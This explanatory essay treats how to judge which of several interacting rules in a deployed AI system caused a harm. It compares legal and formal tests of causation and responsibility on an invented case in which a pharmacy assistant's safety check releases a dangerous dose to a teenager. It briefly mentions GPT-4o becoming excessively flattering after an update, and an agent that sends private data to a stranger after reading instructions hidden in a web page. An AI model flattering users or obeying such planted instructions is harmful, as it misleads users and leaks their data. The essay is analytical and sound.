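# Credit assignment among interacting rules: judging which rule caused a harm

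## The question and an example with three rules

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to an outcome that many parts produced together. A deployed AI system usually runs under several rules at once. A rule is any policy, instruction, filter or other component that can be changed separately and whose presence can alter what the system does, such as a line in a prompt or a filter on the replies. Some rules are guardrails, which developers add to block or change harmful inputs, actions or outputs. When harm occurs while several rules are in force, investigators want to know which of them caused it and how much each one mattered, and they have more than one defensible method for deciding.

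OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected a group of changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that, according to OpenAI, the changes had "looked beneficial individually" but may have tipped the model into sycophancy when combined. If none of them would have done so alone, there is no obvious way to say which one caused it.

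An invented case is easier to analyze. Suppose a pharmacy runs an AI assistant. Rule D is an instruction to give exact doses when a user asks for them. An output check then holds back any reply that contains an exact dose, unless one of two release rules applies. Rule C releases the reply if the user claims to be a clinician, and rule P releases it if the account has professional status. A teenager logs in on a parent's professional account, claims to be a nurse, asks for an exact dose and receives a dangerous one. All three rules are in force, and their conditions are all met.

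### Three questions and four purposes

Someone investigating this overdose might ask whether rule C caused it, or how large C's share was, given that D and P were also in force. Leaving this case aside, they might ask how much C adds to the rate of dangerous doses over a hundred thousand conversations. These questions sound alike, and an investigator can easily answer one while believing they have answered another.

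Philosophers call causation in a single case "token causation" and a general causal tendency "type causation". *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of the first and "drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of the second. Either kind of claim can be true without the other. Drowsy driving causes crashes even if a burst tyre caused a particular crash. Similarly, a release rule that contributed to one overdose might still lower the overall overdose rate if it spares enough real nurses from guessing.

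In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of how computer scientists explain the behaviour of software, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) treat causation as a yes-or-no matter and responsibility as a matter of degree. An event's responsibility is how much it contributed to an effect, relative to the other events that contributed. The survey also distinguishes backward-looking analysis, which starts from something that has already happened and suits debugging, from forward-looking analysis, which suits the design stage and measures how much power a component has over outcomes that may never happen.

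The OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both cover events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). These definitions help to determine whether the pharmacy has had an incident, but they provide no way to choose among D, C and P. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft EU code of practice called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to carry one out.

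The question worth answering depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs a practical change that will stop this failure. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends private data to a stranger after reading malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The developer could clean the agent's inputs more thoroughly or block the agent from sites known to carry such instructions. Both repairs are worthwhile, and the developer can make either one without deciding whether the weak input cleaning or the web page mattered more.

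Prevention concerns future cases, most of them unlike the one that prompted the inquiry. For this purpose the rate matters, and so does the good a rule does, since rule C also lets real clinicians get answers. Some economists have even doubted that prevention needs a notion of cause at all. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, trace this view to Ronald Coase's 1960 paper on social cost. On this view, if the law aims only to maximize social welfare, a court should compare the efficiency of the injurer's and the injured party's activities, and asking who caused the harm is a distraction.

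That argument is much weaker when the purpose is to assign blame. Blame falls on the people who wrote or approved the rules, and it depends on what they knew or should have foreseen. A rule can be a cause of a harm for which nobody is to blame, for example if a careful team could not have predicted how two filters would combine.

When the purpose is compensation, the shares must add up to a fixed loss, a constraint the other purposes lack. In a 2022 preface to a companion paper, Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the legal economist Bruno Deffains describes compensating victims as historically the basic function of civil liability, and preventing antisocial conduct as a further aim. Ferey and Dehez consider how to divide the loss after the damage has occurred, and care more about fairness than about the incentives the division creates. Sidhu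 and colleagues list identifying causal factors, improving accountability and lowering the risk of recurrence as benefits of collecting incident data. These aims are compatible, but one analysis will rarely serve them all. Shares that add up to 100 per cent may give a court what it needs without showing an engineer what to change.

### From chess programs to chains of rules

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem and posed it for programs that learn from success and failure. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions but gets only one result, a win or a loss, at the end. Minsky asked whether, if a win took a million decisions, each could be given a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the parts are nearly independent, and that systems built that way are correspondingly weak at solving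 problems. He gave the example of a program by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write other programs of 64 instructions, starting at random and favouring individual instructions that had appeared in successful attempts. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, and that rewarding instructions one at a time should not be expected to work.

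John Holland, the computer scientist best known for genetic algorithms, offered a way to pass credit along chains of if-then rules. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, dates the scheme to Holland's 1980 revision of his rule-learning programs and explains the name, the bucket brigade, by the lines of firefighters who hand water from one to the next. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, sets out a simplified version:

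1. The program keeps a number for each rule, the rule's strength.
2. Every rule that matches the current situation enters a bid, which is a fixed fraction of its strength, and the program picks one rule to fire, with odds in proportion to the bids.
3. The program subtracts the bid from the strength of the rule that fired and adds it to the strength of the rule that fired one step earlier.
4. The last rule in the chain receives its payment from the external reward.

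If each rule bids a tenth of its strength, a rule of strength 100 whose successor has strength 500 gives up 10, gains 50 and ends at 140. Over many repetitions, credit passes back from the end of a chain to the early rules that made the result possible. Grefenstette proved that once the strengths settle, every rule in a chain has the same strength, though he noted that real runs are unlikely to reach that equilibrium.

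The scheme credits rules for their general tendency to help, so it doesn't show which rule caused a particular outcome. Holland claimed, in a passage Bull quotes, that "stage-setting" rules earn credit if they help "on average". The scheme also does little to separate the effects of rules that act at the same moment. Holland's full system simply stipulates that such rules split the credit equally, and Minsky had doubted a similar stipulation.

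### Counterfactuals, models and baselines

Most methods for judging what caused a single harm rely on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. David Hume gave the classic formula in 1748: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Applying this formula to a system with many interlocking parts requires an orderly way to work out what would have happened, which structural causal models provide.

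Such a model consists of variables and equations. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. One variable records whether lightning struck, another whether the arsonist lit the match, and a third whether the forest burned. The equation for the fire variable sets it to 1 if either of the other two is 1. The background conditions, dry wood and oxygen, are exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left but never the reverse.

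An intervention fixes the value of one variable and discards the equation that would normally set it, leaving the other equations unchanged. Fixing the lightning at 0 simplifies the equation for the fire to "fire = match". Fixing the fire at 0, as if someone had doused it, doesn't change whether lightning struck. The analyst uses the general knowledge in the model, such as the fact that lightning can start fires, to judge a specific event, such as whether arson caused the fire of 10 June 2000.

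The judgement holds only relative to the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They regard this as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which model better represents the situation. That seems right for software audits, where engineers can often settle which model is better by reading the code.

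Every counterfactual about a rule also needs a baseline, the state that counts as the rule's absence. "Without rule D" might mean that someone deletes the instruction, restores last month's wording, or replaces it with an instruction to refuse, and the assistant could behave differently in each case. Some philosophers treat causation itself as contrastive. On this view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full causal claim has the form "this rather than that caused this outcome rather than that one". Lawyers also choose a baseline, though they usually don't call it that. When Ferey and Dehez ask what would have happened without a wrongdoer's act, they mean what would have happened if that person had not acted wrongfully, so the comparison for a speeding driver is a driver within the limit rather than no driver at all.

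With baselines fixed, the harm function v(S) gives, for each set of rules S, the harm or probability of harm when exactly those rules are in force and every other rule is at its baseline. Ferey and Dehez use the same function for people who jointly injure someone. They set the value for the empty set, which they call the "normal course of events", at zero, and they point out that every value is hypothetical except the one for the full set, which is the harm that actually occurred. In software, an auditor can often test the hypothetical cases by switching rules off and running the request again, but each added rule doubles the number of combinations. Three rules have 8, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million.

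### The dosage example in full

In the pharmacy example, let D, C and P each equal 1 if the corresponding rule is in force and 0 if it is at its baseline. The background facts stay fixed: the teenager asks for a dose, claims to be a nurse and uses a professional account. Two intermediate variables represent whether the assistant drafts an exact dose and whether the check would release it.

- Draft = D
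- Release = C or P
- Harm = Draft and Release, which comes to D and (C or P)

The baseline for D is an assistant that gives general information and refers the user to a pharmacist. The baseline for C is a check that ignores what users claim about themselves, and the baseline for P is a check that ignores account status. The table lists every combination.

| Rules in force (S) | D | C | P | What the teenager receives | v(S) |
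|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | General information | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing: the check holds back the dose | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | General information | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | General information | 0 |
| D, C | 1 | 1 | 0 | The dangerous dose | 1 |
| D, P | 1 | 0 | 1 | The dangerous dose | 1 |
| C, P | 0 | 1 | 1 | General information | 0 |
| D, C, P (the actual case) | 1 | 1 | 1 | The dangerous dose | 1 |

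The same pattern also occurs outside software. Ferey and Dehez work through a case in which three firms pour a chemical into a salmon pond. The fish die once the total passes 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. The large polluter's 50 units kill the fish only if at least one small polluter adds its 30, just as D needs C or P.

A different baseline would change the numbers. Suppose the assistant still gave the dangerous dose half the time without rule D, because its training inclined it to answer. The values for C alone, P alone, and C and P together would each be 0.5, while the value with no rules would stay at 0 because the check would hold the dose back. D would look a good deal less important, even though the actual conversation was the same.

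The table also leaves out how the check reaches its decision. The equations treat C and P as working in parallel. A check that reads C first and stops at the first match would produce the same eight values, but it would never have reached P in the teenager's conversation. An auditor who knew this would want an extra variable to represent it.

The eight values also don't give a harm rate, because they describe one user with one set of background facts. To calculate the rate, the auditor would have to know how often people falsely claim to be clinicians, how often someone borrows a professional account, and how often both happen at once. The established methods disagree about this example even when the model, the baselines and the background facts are all agreed. They differ on whether C and P were causes at all and on how much of the harm should be attributed to D.

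## Deciding whether a rule was a cause

### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test for causation, a factor is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, with everything else running as before. To apply the test to the pharmacy, an auditor switches off each of the three rules in turn, leaving the other two in force. Without D, the teenager receives only general information, so D is a but-for cause. Without C, the check still releases the dose because the account has professional status, and without P, it still releases the dose because the user claims to be a nurse. Neither C nor P is a but-for cause, although switching off both would have prevented the overdose.

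Ferey and Dehez restate the test using the harm function v. A rule's marginal contribution to a set is the change in v when that rule is added to the others in the set. A rule is a but-for cause if its marginal contribution to the full set equals the whole harm. D's marginal contribution is v(D, C, P) − v(C, P) = 1 − 0 = 1. C's is v(D, C, P) − v(D, P) = 1 − 1 = 0, and P's is also 0. The test does not count contributions to smaller sets, such as the increase in harm from 0 to 1 if C were added when D was the only rule in force.

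The dosage case is one of overdetermination, which means that more than one factor, or set of factors, would have been enough for the harm. Two lists describe its structure:

- The minimal sufficient sets are {D, C} and {D, P}. The rules in either set produce the harm without help from the remaining rule, and they would not do so if one of them were missing.
- The minimal preventing sets are {D} and {C, P}. Switching off every rule in either set prevents the harm, and switching off only part of the set does not.

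An auditor who has listed either the sufficient sets or the preventing sets can derive the other list, because preventing the harm means removing at least one rule from every sufficient set. The preventing sets are more useful to an engineer, since each one is a possible repair.

Testing rules one at a time also gives effects that can't be read as shares of the harm, because they may not add up to it. Suppose a harm needs two rules. Switching off either one reduces the harm from 1 to 0, so the effects sum to 2. If either rule alone is enough to cause the harm, switching off one changes nothing, and the effects sum to 0. In the pharmacy, the effects are 1 for D and 0 for each release rule. They happen to sum to 1, but with one release rule instead of two, they would sum to 2. An auditor who saw the total of 1 might wrongly conclude that D accounts for the entire harm.

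### Two fires, and attempts to save the test

Lawyers often illustrate overdetermination with a case in which two people carelessly start separate fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires merge and burn it down. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause, because the other would have done the same damage. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, calls this conclusion absurd.

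A few courts and scholars insist on the but-for test anyway. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, cite the US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in Burrage v. United States as an example. They also dispute the common assumption that overdetermination is rare. Overdetermination may well be common in software, since developers often write several rules for the same purpose.

Some people defend the test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "the destruction of the house by two fires", then each fire was necessary for it. Similarly, an auditor could define the pharmacy's harm as a dose released on two grounds, which would make C and P both but-for causes. Wright and Puppe object that this method assumes the answer it is supposed to find. It could also make anything a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, for example, the hat becomes necessary for the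 injury. In the pharmacy, the harm is that a teenager received a dangerous dose, regardless of how many grounds there were for releasing it.

Another proposal is to test the competing factors as a group. German criminal lawyers use a formula that counts each of several conditions as a cause if the effect would still occur without any one of them, but not without all of them. C and P would both qualify. Wright and Puppe object that the group can include an irrelevant factor. Switching off C, P and a spelling rule together would also prevent the overdose, so the formula would count the spelling rule as a cause even though it had nothing to do with the overdose. Allowing only minimal sets solves that problem. Wright and Puppe also object that the formula gives the same answer whether both factors acted or one acted before the other could, and this objection is harder to answer.

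The philosopher David Lewis suggested looking for a chain of events in which each link depends on the one before. According to Wright and Puppe, this works if something cuts off the rival process early, but it fails if the rival process is still under way when the harm occurs. It also fails for the merged fires. Lewis dismissed cases like the fires as useless for testing theories because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe answer that almost everyone firmly believes both fires were causes.

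### The NESS test

Many courts accept a factor as a cause if it was either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing factors. This test handles the two fires but not Paul's car, an example from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that Ferey and Dehez discuss. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on a car parked at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the edge. One person's weight would not have moved the car past the kerb, but any two people's would have, so no one person's weight was necessary or sufficient.

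A New York court faced a similar problem in 1904. In Warren v. Parkhurst, which Wright describes, 26 mill owners had each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's property useless. The court held that the defendants had caused the injury together, though none had caused it alone.

To handle such cases, Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from an idea that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed in 1959. A factor is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed, were sufficient for the harm, and would not have been sufficient without it. Able's push passes because Able and Baker were enough together and Baker was not enough alone. Baker's and Charlie's pushes pass in the same way. Each of the two fires passes because it belongs to a sufficient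 set that leaves out the other fire.

In the pharmacy, C passes the NESS test because {D, C} was sufficient and D alone was not. P passes for the same reason with {D, P}, and D passes because it is necessary to both sets. A factor that belongs to every sufficient set is also a but-for cause, so Wright treats the but-for test as a special case of NESS. Requiring the factor to be necessary to its set excludes irrelevant details. Wright's example is a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who started the fire. The ribbon can be added to a sufficient set, but it isn't necessary to that set, which was already sufficient without it.

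The test is harder to apply in cases of pre-emption, where one factor brings about the harm before a second factor that would also have done so can act. Suppose one fire destroys the house before the other arrives. Wright says only the earlier fire was a cause. A fire can burn down a house only if the house is still standing when the fire reaches it, and that condition was missing for the later fire.

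Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, doubts that the word "sufficient" is clear enough for this use. In an example adapted from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire's poison a cause of death. Wright would add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death with or without that condition, because if she isn't alive at that point, she has already died of something else. Halpern also asks whether, if the condition does belong in the set, the set should mention that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

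Causal models can give the word a definite meaning. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), by Sander Beckers, sets out a formal version in which a cause leads to its effect through a chain of direct links, each of which passes the NESS test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), by Joseph Halpern, also uses causal models to build a NESS-style definition. Halpern identified conditions under which it agrees with his and Pearl's earlier definition, and all the examples he and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

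### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The Halpern-Pearl definition relies entirely on the variables and equations of a causal model. It comes in three versions: the original of 2001, an update of 2005, and a modification by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. All three define an actual cause, which is a cause of one particular event, and all three have the same three-part structure. One or more factors together are an actual cause of a harm if they satisfy these clauses:

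- **AC1.** The factors were present and the harm occurred.
- **AC2.** Changing the factors would have prevented the harm, possibly while the analyst holds certain other variables fixed.
- **AC3.** No smaller group of these factors satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this clause, Halpern notes, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

The versions differ only in AC2. The earlier two let the auditor fix other variables at values they did not actually have, so an auditor testing whether C was a cause can suppose that P was off. The dose then goes out when C is on but not when C is off, so the harm depends on C.

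As a safeguard, the earlier versions also require that, with C on and P off, the harm still occurs when the auditor sets any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Draft and Release were both 1, and fixing either of them at 1 does not stop the dose, so C passes and is a cause by itself, as is P.

Halpern's modification lets the auditor hold variables fixed only at their actual values. P was actually on, so the auditor can no longer hold it off while testing C. If C is off and P is on, the dose still goes out, and fixing Draft or Release at 1 makes no difference, so C alone is not a cause. Switching off both C and P prevents the harm, but switching off only one does not, so {C, P} is a joint cause and C is part of it. D is a cause on all three versions of the definition because it is a but-for cause, and all three count but-for causes as causes.

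Halpern proved that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. In the dosage example, the causes under the modified definition are the minimal preventing sets, {D} and {C, P}. Under the earlier definitions, as under the NESS test, every rule that belongs to a minimal sufficient set is a cause. Of these approaches, only the modified definition distinguishes a rule that was indispensable from one that had a substitute. Halpern concedes that calling C and P causes outright also has some merit.

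Software engineers have adapted the definition to programs with optional features. In one approach that Baier and colleagues survey, a cause is a minimal combination of feature settings that always produces the fault, however the other features are set, provided that some other configuration avoids it. In the pharmacy example, this approach would give two causes, "D and C both on" and "D and P both on". An engineer who expected a list of repairs could easily misread each cause as meaning that both rules must be removed.

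The revisions responded to examples in which the definition gave strange answers. In one, a person loads a gun that its owner never fires, while someone else loads and fires another gun and kills a prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death. The 2005 update fixed this by strengthening the safeguard, but it still gave strange answers about elections. If a candidate beats a rival by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted for the rival are not causes of the victory under the updated definition. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, they become causes under the updated definition but not under the modified one.

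Halpern says no one can convincingly prove that a definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that it is useful. Philosophers continue to propose others. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) examines seven that Andreas and Günther have published since 2020. Andreas and Günther contrast accounts based on sufficient sets, such as NESS, with counterfactual accounts, such as Halpern and Pearl's. Beckers proves that their latest definition can take either form and gives the same verdicts in both. For an auditor, how a test handles particular cases may therefore matter more than which family it belongs to.

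### When one rule acts first

The pharmacy has a case of pre-emption if its output check reads C first and stops there, without reaching P. To represent this, the model needs two more variables:

- C fires = C
- P fires = P and not (C fires)
- Release = (C fires) or (P fires)

C still fails the but-for test, because if C had been off, the check would have gone on to P, which would have released the dose anyway. But P did not fire in the actual conversation, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition lets the auditor hold that fact fixed. With "P fires" held at 0, switching off C prevents the release and the harm, so C is now a cause by itself.

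P, by contrast, is not a cause or even part of one. C has already fired, so switching off P changes nothing, even when other variables are held at their actual values.

Both versions of the check have the same harm function, so any method that uses only that function will give the same result for both. An auditor has to look at the code or the logs to detect pre-emption.

This way of handling pre-emption comes from an example in philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that records only who threw, the two throws play the same role. Halpern's model adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit it, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so Suzy's throw was the cause.

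Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, reject this verdict. They object that the argument for it relies on a situation nobody in the story could choose to bring about, in which Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock still misses the bottle. They prefer to compare only what the people involved could have done, and on that basis they hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same person simultaneously, each unaware of the other. They argue that morality and the law would hold both assassins responsible, even if physics determines which bullet arrives first.

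The objection is strong when the purpose is to assign blame. If two teams wrote C and P, and both were willing to release a dangerous dose on weak evidence, the order in which the check happens to read their rules is a poor reason to blame only one team. The objection is weaker against a claim about what happened inside the software. Whether P fired is a fact that an engineer can check in the logs, even if nobody chose that outcome. The engineer needs to know about both rules either way, since removing only C would leave P to release the next dose.

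### How the model affects the answer

Adding variables to a model can change which events count as causes. In Halpern's example, either lightning or a match could have started a forest fire. Adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" makes lightning the only cause. The resulting equations have the same form as those for the check that reads C first. If the model instead has separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", lightning and the match each count as a cause.

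Halpern considers this a strength, because including such variables suggests that the analyst cares about how the fire came about. In an audit it is also a risk, because someone who wanted to clear rule P could remove it from the list of causes by adding one variable to the model. A sensible precaution is to allow only variables that correspond to something the software computes.

Analysts can also decide in advance which variables they may count as causes and which they may hold fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the modified definition with an explicit list of each. Choosing which variables to allow on the second list can involve a value judgement. In an example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), gender affects both a person's salary and how reliable the person seems, and both affect loan repayment. An analyst might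 consider it legitimate to take salary into account but not perceived reliability.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the values that each variable can take in the model. Halpern's 2014 paper discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only discharge everything or nothing, the smaller discharge was not a cause. If the larger polluter could have discharged 4 units, the smaller discharge was a cause on the earlier definition, because the injury would then have depended on it. Similarly, an auditor who models a filter with an adjustable threshold as simply on or off may clear another rule, even though the harm would have depended on that rule at a different threshold.

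Further difficulties appear when one component reacts to another. In a puzzle that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, and the victim survives. With the poisoning held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poisoning without it.

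Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, looked for similar problems among software agents playing the card game Goofspiel. They proposed a condition that accounts for how each agent's choices depend on earlier events. In most games with 12 actions in total, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition identified at least two actions that violated the condition, and the but-for test identified at least three. Reading these results as errors depends on accepting the condition, but they suggest that the bodyguard puzzle is not an isolated case. AI agents constantly respond to one another's actions, and some filters do too.

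### When outcomes are random

The dosage model always gives the same result, but a real assistant may answer the same request safely one time and dangerously the next. In that case, an auditor can estimate the probability that a factor was a but-for cause, called the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm occurred.

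Suppose a rule raises the rate of harm from 2 to 10 per thousand conversations. Over 100,000 conversations, there would be 1,000 harms with the rule and 200 without it. At most 200 of the 1,000 harms would have happened anyway, so at least 800 would not have happened without the rule. The probability of necessity is therefore at least (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8.

This calculation assumes no confounding, meaning that conversations with the rule are otherwise comparable to those without it. Assigning the rule to conversations at random would ensure this. If the pharmacy had instead turned the rule on only for hospital accounts, whose users ask about more dangerous drugs, part of the increase might come from the users. Tian and Pearl provide a correction for such cases, but it requires experimental results as well as ordinary records.

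The answer is exactly 0.8 only if the rule also never prevents a harm, an assumption known as monotonicity. Without it, 0.8 is a lower bound, and with these figures the true value could be as high as 1. Rule C might well violate the assumption, since it spares real nurses from guessing. If it prevented 50 of the 200 harms that would have occurred without it, only 150 of the 1,000 harms that occurred with it would have happened anyway, and the rule was necessary for the other 850. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that monotonicity is an assumption about individual cases, and develops ways to estimate the upper and lower bounds without it.

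Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk. If there is no confounding, more than doubling the risk implies a probability of necessity above one half. The rule in this example multiplies the risk by five.

A rule can have a high probability of necessity and still rarely lead to harm. Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the factor would produce the harm in a case that had neither. With the same figures and both assumptions, it is (10 − 2) / 998, or about 0.008. The rule was necessary for 80 per cent of the harms that occurred under it, but adding it to a harmless conversation would cause harm less than 1 per cent of the time.

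Probabilities of necessity for different rules need not sum to 1. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives out 1,000 dangerous doses in a year, and none of them would have gone out without D. In 700 cases the user only claimed to be a clinician, in 200 the user only had a professional account, and in 100 both were true. D was necessary in all 1,000 cases, C in 700 and P in 200, so the probabilities are 1, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 1.9. The total exceeds 1 because a dose that needed both D and a release rule counts towards both. The 100 doses with two grounds for release count only towards D, because neither release rule was necessary.

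These probabilities describe a group of cases, and it is harder to say what would have happened in a single run of a random system. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit such a system's behaviour equally well but imply different outcomes for a particular run if one action had been different.

### What an audit would report

The table lists the causes that an audit of the teenager's conversation would report under each test.

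| Test | If the check considers C and P together | If the check reads C first and stops |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, one rule at a time | D | D |
| But-for, applied to minimal sets of rules | D; C and P jointly | D; C and P jointly |
| NESS, as Wright applies it | D, C and P | D and C |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 versions | D, C and P | D and C |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified version | D; C and P jointly | D and C |

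An audit that tested one rule at a time would point the pharmacy towards removing D, the instruction that lets real clinicians get exact doses, and would miss the option of tightening both release rules. If the check reads C first, an audit based on NESS or any version of Halpern-Pearl would correctly find that P played no part in this overdose, but the pharmacy might then leave P in place, where it could cause the next one. An audit based on the probability of necessity would show how often each rule mattered over the year, but not which ones acted in this conversation. If the check considers C and P together, a NESS audit would list all three rules without showing that C had a substitute and D did not.

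## Degrees of responsibility and blame

### Counting changes

D, C and P are all causes of the overdose under the NESS test, but the test does not show that the overdose depended more heavily on D. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a numerical measure of such differences. A factor's degree of responsibility for a harm is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would turn the factor into a but-for cause. A factor that was not an actual cause has a degree of 0.

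Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference. But if five of the other voters had backed the rival, the result would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, it would be 1/501. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and those voters each have a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

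Chockler and Halpern call the imagined situation, here the closer vote, a contingency. In the pharmacy, switching D off would have prevented the overdose, so D needs no contingency and its degree of responsibility is 1. C becomes a but-for cause only after one change, switching P off, so its degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, P's degree is also 1/2.

If adding a rule never reduces the harm, as in this example, an auditor can also get these numbers from the minimal preventing sets. A rule's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. D forms a set by itself, so its degree is 1, while C and P form a set of two, so each has a degree of 1/2. A degree of 1/2 means that removing the rule prevents the harm only if one other rule is also removed.

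Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check whether a system can tolerate faults. If a program must reach some condition at least once, and reaches it in three different states, each state has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program still meets the requirement if any two fail. When the outcome is a harm, the same redundancy makes it harder to prevent, because low degrees mean that no small repair involving those rules will work.

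### Why the numbers are not shares

The three degrees of responsibility in the pharmacy case sum to 2. The degrees sum to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. Chockler and Halpern use Suzy and Billy's bottle, which they suppose is worth $100, to show the difficulty of using degrees to divide compensation. If the rocks hit together and either alone would have broken the bottle, each child has a degree of 1/2, and charging each $50 looks natural. If it took both rocks to break the bottle, each child has a degree of 1, and charging each $100 would pay the owner twice the bottle's value.

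A low degree doesn't mean that a rule had little power either. If the pharmacy had ten release rules and the teenager satisfied them all, each would have a degree of 1/10, although any one of them alone would have released the same dose. A team could lower its rule's degree by adding copies of the rule.

The order in which the check reads its rules also affects C's degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern do not count holding a variable at its actual value as a change. If the check reads C first, an auditor can therefore hold fixed that P did not fire, which gives C a degree of 1. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a later version of the measure that fits the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. This version divides 1 by the sum of the number of factors in the joint cause and the number of variables held fixed, so C's degree drops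 back to 1/2.

| Rule | Check considers C and P together | Check reads C first, 2004 version | Check reads C first, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| P | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, including any that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. To calculate it, an auditor lists the situations the agent considered possible, multiplies the degree of responsibility in each by the probability the agent gave it, and adds the results.

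Suppose the person who wrote C expected a conversation like the teenager's, knew that D was in force, and was 90 per cent sure that P was not live. C's degree of responsibility would be 1 if P was not live and 1/2 if it was. The writer's degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95.

An author who knew for certain that P was live would have a degree of blame of only 1/2. That is hard to accept as a moral judgment, because knowing about one hole in a safety check is a poor excuse for making another.

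An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome can differ greatly from its degree of blame. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

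The person who wrote D could be in a similar position. If they were 95 per cent sure that the output check would hold back every exact dose, their degree of blame for the overdose is only 0.05, even though D's degree of responsibility is 1.

That low figure might reflect carelessness. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 when judged by what the doctor actually believed. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known the drug's documented side effects and measured the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high when judged by what the doctor should have believed. If the pharmacy's documentation described both release rules, whoever wrote D should have known about them too.

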